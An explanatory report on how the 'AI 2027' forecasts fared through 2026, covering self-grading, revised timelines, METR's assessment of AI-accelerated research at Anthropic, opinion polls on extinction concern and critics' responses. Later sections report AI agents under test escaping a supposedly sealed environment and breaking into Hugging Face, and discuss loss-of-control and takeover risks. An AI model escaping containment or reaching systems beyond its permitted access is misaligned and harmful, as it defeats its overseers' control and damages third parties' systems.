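Events in 2026 also suggest that the administration cared more about what AI could do than about who had forecast it correctly. Platformer attributes a change of attitude at the White House to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that had proved very capable at finding security flaws. Officials who had ended mandatory testing now opposed the company's plan to extend access to the model from about 50 companies to 120, and *AI 2027* did not have to regain its reputation before they changed position.

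Marcus blames the forecasters for a different effect on policy. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because years of talk about imminent AGI had convinced the government it needed these systems. He offers no evidence that Hegseth paid attention to safety campaigners, and the companies had been making larger promises to more powerful people. But his account and the officials' statements can both be true, because a government can believe forecasts that AI will be powerful and still reject warnings that it will be dangerous.

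### Attention gained and trust at risk

AI 2027 was meant to start a broad conversation, and it did. Whether the date in its title was worth the risk depends on how much of the audience the date attracted, how much of it will leave if the date passes, and who else loses listeners. An invented example shows why the last of these matters. Suppose a dated title brings a million readers and an undated one would have brought 200,000. If 2027 is quiet and half of the million stop listening, the authors still have 300,000 more listeners than they would have had with the undated title. But suppose other safety advocates, who never named a year, have four million listeners and lose a tenth of them, or 400,000. The field as a whole then has 100,000 fewer listeners than it would have had with the undated title.

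In this example the authors gain while their colleagues lose, which is what Yudkowsky meant by "more cooperative actors". It also explains how Kokotajlo and Toner could reasonably disagree about the same forecast. If spillover were 5% instead of 10%, the field would have a net gain of 100,000. No study has measured the actual spillover rate.

By the end of 2025 the campaigners had already gained from the warning, but most of the loss of credibility had only been predicted. The hostile verdicts came largely from people who had never supported the campaigners, while Toner, Krueger and Lunt were describing what they expected after 2027. Their fear may itself have done harm if it led others to keep quiet about dates they believed, as officials do when they overestimate how badly the public will react to a false alarm.

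The value of attention also depends on when the danger comes. If AI becomes uncontrollable in 2028, reaching a million people in 2025 matters more than having a good reputation in 2035, and "AI 2027" was right to use the year its authors thought most likely. If it takes 20 years, most of the laws and research will come after 2027, and the people asking for them will first have to explain why the scenario did not come true on time.

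## How the forecasts scored in 2026

The first part of *AI 2027* that anyone could check was its account of 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared that account with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In November, Lifland, Kokotajlo and four colleagues concluded that an important part of the scenario, AI speeding up AI research, was happening about five months early. Both findings can be true because the February figure averaged many measures, while the November finding concerned a single measure at one company.

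### From a prediction to a multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation is simple enough to work out by hand. The company was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so the multiplier is roughly

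2 months / 6 months ≈ 0.33.

The same four-month delay on a two-year prediction would give a multiplier of 24/28, or about 0.86. Most of the predictions for 2025 covered only a few months, so a small delay could produce a very low one.

Other results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, though Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any company had trained a model with much more of it than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

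Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results by averaging over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because some categories contain more predictions than others. For example, if a scenario has three predictions about revenue, all on schedule (a multiplier of 1), and one about research speed with a multiplier of 0.4, the average of the four predictions is 0.85, but the average of the two categories is 0.7. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the category average was the better indicator, although it made their scenario look worse.

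In July they added a note saying that more data had come in and that a preliminary analysis put the pace at about 75%. The note did not list the new data, so readers could not tell whether AI had sped up or the later predictions had been easier to meet.

A difference of ten percentage points in the pace of progress shifts the dates by several months. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

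Neither figure means that the forecast had failed, because Lifland had expected progress to be slower than in the scenario.

### What self-grading can hide

Forecasters who grade themselves choose what to compare their predictions with. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported two comparisons for AI's coding time horizon, the length of coding task it can usually complete. The horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in their published chart, which was drawn incorrectly. A less candid forecaster could have reported only the first figure.

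Some of the results also depended on the authors' own judgment. Nobody directly observes how much AI speeds up software research, and they rated this speed-up as behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. For the written predictions, they had to decide how much inaccuracy to forgive. They accepted the scenario's description of coding agents as broadly right, though it had people using the agents through Slack or Teams, which they acknowledged was not especially common.

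The forecasters published all the numerical predictions and outcomes in a spreadsheet, so a sceptic can grade them again. But even an independent grader would check only the least controversial part of the story. A correct prediction of OpenAI's revenue shows some understanding of the industry, but it is little evidence of whether an AI system will later deceive its makers.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

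The authors' forecasts are easy to misread as a series of dates for one event. They concern several milestones, and the most demanding come last:

- A superhuman coder, the milestone in the 2025 model, takes over AI researchers' coding work. Later posts forecast "full coding automation", a similar but not identical milestone.
- A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather keep its automated researchers and dismiss all the human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
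- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every task, and could automate all white-collar work.

On the day the scenario came out, Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", summarised it as AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. In January 2026 HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, relaying a Guardian article, reported that the authors had moved their forecasts for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland's account of how his median changed in November.

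| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario's authors | AGI | 2027 most likely, medians somewhat later |
| Later in 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Median 2030 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo and co-authors | Autonomous coding | Early 2030s |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo and co-authors | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full coding automation | Median 2029 |
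| February 2026 | Lifland | Full coding automation | Median early 2030s |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Before November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | Median about 2030 |
| November 2026 | All six authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | All six authors of the update | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

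The authors' medians had been later than 2027 from the start, so they had postponed their prediction by less than the four or more years that a newspaper reader could easily have inferred in January. The change in November was larger than it looks, because Kokotajlo's February median of 2029 was for automating coding alone, and by November he thought that AI would probably take over all of AI research in 2027.

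These forecasters moved their dates both earlier and later as evidence arrived, whereas a doomsday prophet moves the date only later. This counts in their favour, although it does not make their latest date right.

### The report that brought 2027 back

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff.

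METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusions, including its statement that the true acceleration could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

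Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. A simple calculation gives the same figure, by taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

In the scenario, AI first speeds up progress this much about five months later, in spring 2027. Yet in February the same authors had rated this measure behind schedule. Part of the change may reflect better information, since the February figure was their own estimate, while METR had seen Anthropic's data. The measure matters more than most because faster research produces the scenario's rapid takeoff, whereas OpenAI's valuation could lag for years without delaying it.

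They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
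| Use the authors' older model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 figure | Median February 2027 |

The results look consistent, but the methods rely on much of the same evidence. If Anthropic's past year was unusual, most of the results could be wrong in the same direction.

The earliest date depends on a model that had just failed a test. In August, Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November, and the other authors' versions had given even less. When something that unlikely happens, the cause may be a faulty model rather than chance, and selecting the few simulations that happened to match does not fix the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. These forecasters, whom others had accused of exaggeration, had substantially underestimated how quickly AI would speed up research.

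### Doubts about the doubling

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that some team members disagreed with each other about the evidence.

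Outsiders could not settle these disagreements because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. Jessica Taylor complained in 2019 about timelines whose reasons were kept secret, and much the same complaint applies here, although this time METR, an outside group, had seen the evidence.

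Anthropic's public account had been less alarming. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the company said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally true, but it concealed how close the figure was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

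The 80% share is less secure than the doubling. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, points out that it ruled out growth in training compute but not in the computing power researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to

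labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. After allowing for this, Tadepalli (2026) put AI's share below 50% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. By the simple calculation above, a share of 50% would lower the speed-up from 1.7 to about 1.45. The distinction between labour and compute matters for the forecast because AI can help write its successor's software, but a company still has to buy and power the extra computers.

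Anthropic's staff reported much larger benefits, saying in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, which he converts to a gain of about 1.3 times. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI asked about the benefit over an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than over having no AI.

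Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become difficult to run. METR (2026) reported in February that more programmers were refusing to join its study because they did not want to work without AI. Programmers who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the study may underestimate how much AI speeds up their work.

Other explanations for the faster progress do not require AI to be doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that three of four measures of AI progress showed strong evidence of acceleration, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, writes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in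 spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the change. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind caught up with the leaders in 2026, which would be surprising if the best internal models gave their owners a decisive advantage.

The acceleration is fairly well supported, at least on tasks with clear answers. How much of it AI caused is much less certain, and the 2027 forecast depends heavily on that share.

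### From faster research to superintelligence

Even if METR was right about everything, a superhuman AI researcher would still be a step short of an AI that outperforms experts in every field. Tadepalli notes that METR's evidence is not about this step. People who expect a long wait often argue that AI will need data from outside AI research, such as the results of slow work in laboratories or businesses, which better programming will not supply.

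Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence. Mowshowitz thought the authors had changed their dates in the right direction, but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a possibility.

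Naam objects to the measurements. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he estimates the longest real research tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability. These tasks take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustments for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He calculates that the original scenario overstated the length of such tasks by a factor of more than 100, and says the gap is growing.

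If he is right, a benchmark prediction can be on schedule and still give a misleading picture of the work. His figures count against extending the trend straight to full automation, where AI would have to do long and messy tasks as well as short ones. They do not rule out METR's estimate, because METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI assisting human researchers, and an assistant can save a lot of time on short tasks.

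### Todd's scoring of other forecasters

Events had also begun to test forecasts other than *AI 2027*. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI progress with his own predictions and those of several groups. Some of his came from an article he published in March 2025, and others from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined that August.

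Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who expected results in six to 18 months when these leaders promised them in six would have done well.

Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three were within the range he had given and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd and most others were right that AI would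 not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

By his account, events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which made it one of the more accurate forecasts. It was too cautious about how much the largest AI company would be earning in September 2026, predicting $38 billion a year when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd checked many end-of-2026 forecasts in October of that year, which introduced a bias that his headline does not reflect. A forecast of 32% was wrong once the score passed it, but nobody could yet prove a high forecast wrong, because the score still had two months to rise. Early checks therefore find more forecasters too slow than too fast. Todd suspected that his own median forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue might turn out too high, but it was not yet settled.

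This bias is too small to explain the FrontierMath error, but the results also depend on which questions were asked. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. The summary "almost everyone underestimated it" is fair for mathematics and revenue but not for SWE-bench Verified.

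### What events have settled

By the end of November 2026 some claims had a result, while the most frightening had none.

| Claim | Deadline | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score of 85%, in *AI 2027* | Mid-2025 | Too fast, best score 74.5% |
| $90 billion in combined revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic, by superforecasters | End of 2026 | Too low, passed by July |
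| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | Probably far too late, but OpenAI's claimed solution awaits validation |
| Automated AI researcher, an OpenAI goal | March 2028 | Open |
| Superhuman AI researcher, in the November update | End of 2027 | Open |
| AI escapes human control | No agreed date | Open |

The settled claims are mostly about benchmark scores and revenue. They are a reason to take these forecasters seriously on how fast AI improves. They do not show whether a very capable AI would turn against people, because that depends on its goals and the safeguards around it, which benchmarks and revenue don't measure.

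New deadlines also appeared. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. The magazine described this as an outlier and reported that most people in AI safety still thought such extreme risks were more likely years away than months. "Reasonable chance" is as vague as "unlikely" was in the volcano experiment, so if May 2027 passes without either event, listeners will disagree about how wrong Christiano was.

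### If someone slows AI down

The forecast for 2027 applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. This condition is reasonable because Lifland and colleagues were estimating how fast AI would develop if companies continued as they were. But they also called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they persuade enough people, the condition will not be met and nobody will be able to check whether their date was right.

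A slowdown was possible at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for one in September. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

An invented example shows how much a slowdown would change the meaning of a quiet year. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the authors understand AI progress well. If they do, a superhuman AI researcher has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown. If they exaggerate, the chance is 10%. A quiet 2027 should then lower the listener's belief to

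(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25.

If companies do slow down, and this cuts the two chances to 10% and 2%, a quiet year is likely either way and belief falls only to about 48%. As with the repairs for the year 2000 bug, a quiet outcome could mean either that people prevented the harm or that forecasters exaggerated the threat.

Forecasters could also use the condition as an excuse. If companies announced a slowdown but kept training new models much as before, forecasters could blame the announcement for a missed date. To prevent this, they could state beforehand how long a pause must last, and how many leading companies must join it, to count as substantial. A three-month pause might explain a delay of about three months, but not one of three years.

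Evidence from before a slowdown would also help. If Anthropic's index is still rising at nearly twice its old rate when the companies stop, the forecast will have been on course until then, but if the rate has already fallen back, the forecast was failing before anyone intervened. Outsiders could check this only if Anthropic kept publishing the index, including scores for its unreleased models.

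## Whether people stopped listening, 2023 to 2026

Toner and Krueger feared in 2025 that people would stop listening to AI safety advocates if their predictions did not come true on time. A large loss of audience should show up in opinion polls, but few pollsters have asked the same question about AI year after year. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, notes that most surveys on the subject capture opinion at only one point in time.

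The most useful series comes from YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) asked a very large sample shortly after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and YouGov repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* gives the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives the results for March and June 2025. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared concern among liberals and conservatives with 2023 levels, which were 42% for liberals and 45% for conservatives.

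| Date and sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023, 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 20 November 2023, 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024, 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025, 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

### A fall before any deadline had passed

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and December 2024. The smaller surveys have a margin of error of about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. During that time, the laboratories ignored the request for a pause and released stronger models, and no catastrophe followed. Roose spoke of "a crying wolf problem" in the same month as the lowest reading. The fall is consistent with a cry-wolf effect, although no well-known forecast had yet reached its date.

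Fading publicity could also explain the decline. The first survey took place when the letter was in the news, and YouGov notes that people answered two other questions before this one, which may have affected their replies. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) describes a sudden rise that year in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of tracking. If 2023 was an unusual peak, some decline was likely even without any loss of faith in the people giving the warnings.

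Concern rose again by six points by June 2025, although nothing had happened to improve the forecasters' record. *AI 2027* came out between the March and June surveys and may have contributed, but the rise was only slightly larger than sampling error could produce.

The question also measures worry, which is not the same as belief. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance may be very concerned because the outcome would be terrible, and someone who has no confidence in the forecasters may be concerned for other reasons.

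### The winter after GPT-5

If the disappointment of August 2025 and the White House statements that followed had damaged belief in AI warnings, the damage should have appeared over the next few months. Quinnipiac University asked Americans in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In the second poll, 55% of the 1,397 adults expected more harm, up 11 points from the first (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*).

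Concern about work may explain much of that increase. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period. Answers to the harm question also hardly changed in September 2026, when warnings of extinction filled the news and the figure was 53%. The question is therefore a poor test of whether people believe such warnings.

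A YouGov survey from March 2026 is a closer test. *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That group should logically include everyone worried about AI doing so, so concern about AI was perhaps no higher than the 43% recorded the previous June. However, people often worry more about a named danger than about a general category that includes it, so the figure for AI alone could have been higher.

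Answers to questions of this kind can also seem to conflict. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) describes a survey of 1,770 adults that October, in which 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Some of them must also have thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Both could be true, since an AI less intelligent than humans could still do great damage, but the overlap suggests that many people have no settled view for a failed forecast to change.

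### Two parties, one record

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) tracks over a longer period whether people are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The national result has hardly changed since 2023, but only because the parties have moved in opposite directions.

| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
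|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Concern among Republicans fell by ten points, but nine of those points were lost by 2025, two years before the date in *AI 2027*. A missed deadline therefore cannot have caused most of the fall, which makes it different from the loss of credibility that Toner feared. Most of the movement was also at the ends of the political spectrum, where concern fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans and rose by 18 among liberal Democrats.

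Conservatives and liberals had seen the same forecasts and the same quiet years. If they were judging the warnings by their record, both groups should have moved in the same direction, even if by different amounts. They more likely took cues from politicians they trusted, since the Trump administration was championing AI by 2025. But the decline among Republicans had begun by 2024, so the administration's support for AI cannot explain all of it.

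### Losses that a national poll would miss

Nearly a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first weeks. Even if all of them had been American adults, they would have made up only about 0.4% of the adult population, so a national poll would have moved by less than half a point if every one of them had stopped believing in AI risk. If missed dates reduced advocates' credibility in 2025 and 2026, they probably did so among officials, journalists and other people who follow forecasts closely. General surveys include too few of these people to detect the change.

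The evidence about better-informed people is mixed. In the December 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. The more worried group had probably also heard more of the earlier warnings than most people. But people who already fear AI may read more about it, and some who claim to know a great deal do not.

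In June 2025, 47% of all Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 27% of people who used it at least weekly. In that group, 51% expected a positive effect. This difference fits the 2023 forum prediction that daily use without harm would persuade people that AI was safe, but it fits equally well with optimists being the first to use AI.

None of these questions covers whether people remember a failed forecast or how much they trust the independent researchers who warn about AI. A pollster could ask about both in a few minutes, but would need to start before the end of 2027 to have a baseline for later answers.

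### The alarm of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment that should have been sealed and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The British magazine Prospect quotes him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%.

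The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that other current and former Anthropic employees then gave similar warnings, and that Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and that President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race.

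Within days, the firm Public First, working for Politico, asked 2,064 adults about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. In that poll, conducted between 13 and 15 September, 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

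Polls also found support for restricting AI development. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% opposed one. In Quinnipiac's, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, mainly because most thought America had to compete with China and expected medical benefits.

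Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats Politico's result as a measure of how much Americans dislike AI, not as a guide to the real risk. Party differences depended on the question. Republicans and Democrats gave Politico fairly similar answers, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Even at the height of the alarm, 52% told Quinnipiac they worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own, the danger most AI safety forecasts describe.

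The political response was slower than the change in mood. Early in December the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Amodei had published a second essay, listing five things AI legislation should include. OpenAI had agreed to let in some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who check a company's work from the inside. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had reportedly told Congress that he did not know or could not recall most of what members asked him.

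Lost credibility does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In 2025 White House officials dismissed people who had warned of AGI on the grounds that it had not arrived, but Trump's reason for rejecting the Sanders bill did not depend on how accurate the forecasters had been.

### What the alarm reveals about earlier losses

Krueger had feared that a failed forecast would discredit the whole worldview. By September 2026, this had not happened on a scale that polls could detect, but the year he was worried about had not yet begun.

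The alarm also does not rule out damage from the earlier forecasts, because new events and new speakers arrived together. Prospect points out that Coxon and Hubinger said nothing new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written a book on the danger in 2014, and Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published another in 2025. The magazine suggests that Coxon's posts may have been a final straw after growing unease about AI in general.

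Several other explanations are plausible. Political analysts on a podcast from the magazine The Argument discussed how quickly opinion can move once a theoretical danger becomes real, as this one had when a company was hacked. A warning from someone who resigns is also more believable than the same warning from a campaigner, because the person resigning gives something up. James Hammitt, who directs Harvard's centre for risk analysis, told the New York Times reporters Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. If he is right, some of the alarm will fade as people get used to AI, however dangerous it is.

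An invented example shows how a real loss could stay hidden. Suppose that one American in five had heard the earlier forecasts and trusted warnings less as a result. The September news then raised concern by 12 points among these people and by 20 points among everyone else. The national figure would rise by

0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 20 = 18.4 points,

compared with 20 points if nobody had lost any trust. No ordinary poll could detect a gap of 1.6 points, although the forecasts had cut the effect of the news by 40% among those who had heard them.

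*Will AI Kill Us All?*, in The American Conservative, is a first-person account of how failed alarms on other subjects lowered one man's trust in AI warnings without ending it. He grew up practising for nuclear attack under a school desk, then heard for decades that climate change would soon be fatal. He says this made him sceptical of AI warnings, "but that is changing". He began to reconsider after asking a chatbot how AI could cause extinction and finding some of its answers plausible.

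The alarm has also produced new deadlines. The Irish Times reports Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" within a year. The same column puts the chance that AI will kill everyone before the 2030 football World Cup at more than 10%, a figure it attributes to a whistleblower at Anthropic. This claim combines Coxon's date with Hubinger's probability. Hubinger's 10%, spread evenly over ten years, would be about 4% by the summer of 2030, so within weeks of the original posts a newspaper had more than doubled the implied risk by that date. Readers who remember the newspaper's version will hold it against whoever they think said it.

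### Critics who cite failed predictions

Jones (2026) makes the most direct charge in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article on the website of Pull the Plug, a British campaign against the harms of AI. He recalls that Bill Gates promised in 2004 to end spam within two years, and that Musk said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten. People in the industry have also warned for years about lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and Jones says none of this has happened. He complains that he cannot tell whether a newly announced catastrophe is real or a company is about to sell shares.

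His last complaint is his best, because a listener learns nothing from a signal that sounds the same in both cases. The record he cites is weaker evidence against the warnings. The predictions that missed their dates, about spam and Mars, were company leaders' promises of good things. The AI warnings on his list have no deadlines, and Hubinger's ten years had barely begun. Agents had also just broken out of a test and into another company's systems, which is at least a small loss of control. His examples are a good reason to distrust executives who promise a cure for climate change, but they are little evidence of how often safety researchers are wrong.

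*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Its examples include a magazine's 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine and a pundit's 2019 forecast of how deadly the next pandemic would be. Confident predictions of mass death have usually failed, which is a fair reason to start out sceptical. But a pandemic began within months of the 2019 forecast and killed millions, so people who ignored the forecast were worse off even if its number was wrong.

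The longer history in Palladium describes a similar case after the First World War, when writers across the West expected new weapons to destroy civilisation. Civilisation survived, but some of them correctly foresaw the bombing of cities. Their fears also helped to produce the League of Nations and a treaty that limited warships. A prediction of total destruction can be wrong even when the danger behind it is real enough to justify a response.

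### Critics who ask for reasons

*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) claims in its headline material that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong. Ball, a science writer, thinks that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but gave no reasons that an outsider could examine. This is his stronger argument, and it does not depend on any missed date. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI hacking incident. Ball says any journalist could have made up that story, and that Hubinger's 10% seems "plucked out of thin air".

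He also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thinks the incident simply showed poor security at OpenAI. Engineers had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have shut the model down at any time if they had been watching.

Mitchell explains the cause convincingly, but the incident is still not reassuring. Safety advocates worry partly that companies will be careless with more capable systems, and a leading company was careless with this one. But Ball is right that nobody can calculate a 10% chance of extinction from the escape alone. Hubinger's number may honestly reflect what he believes, but listeners can learn little from it until he explains how he arrived at it.

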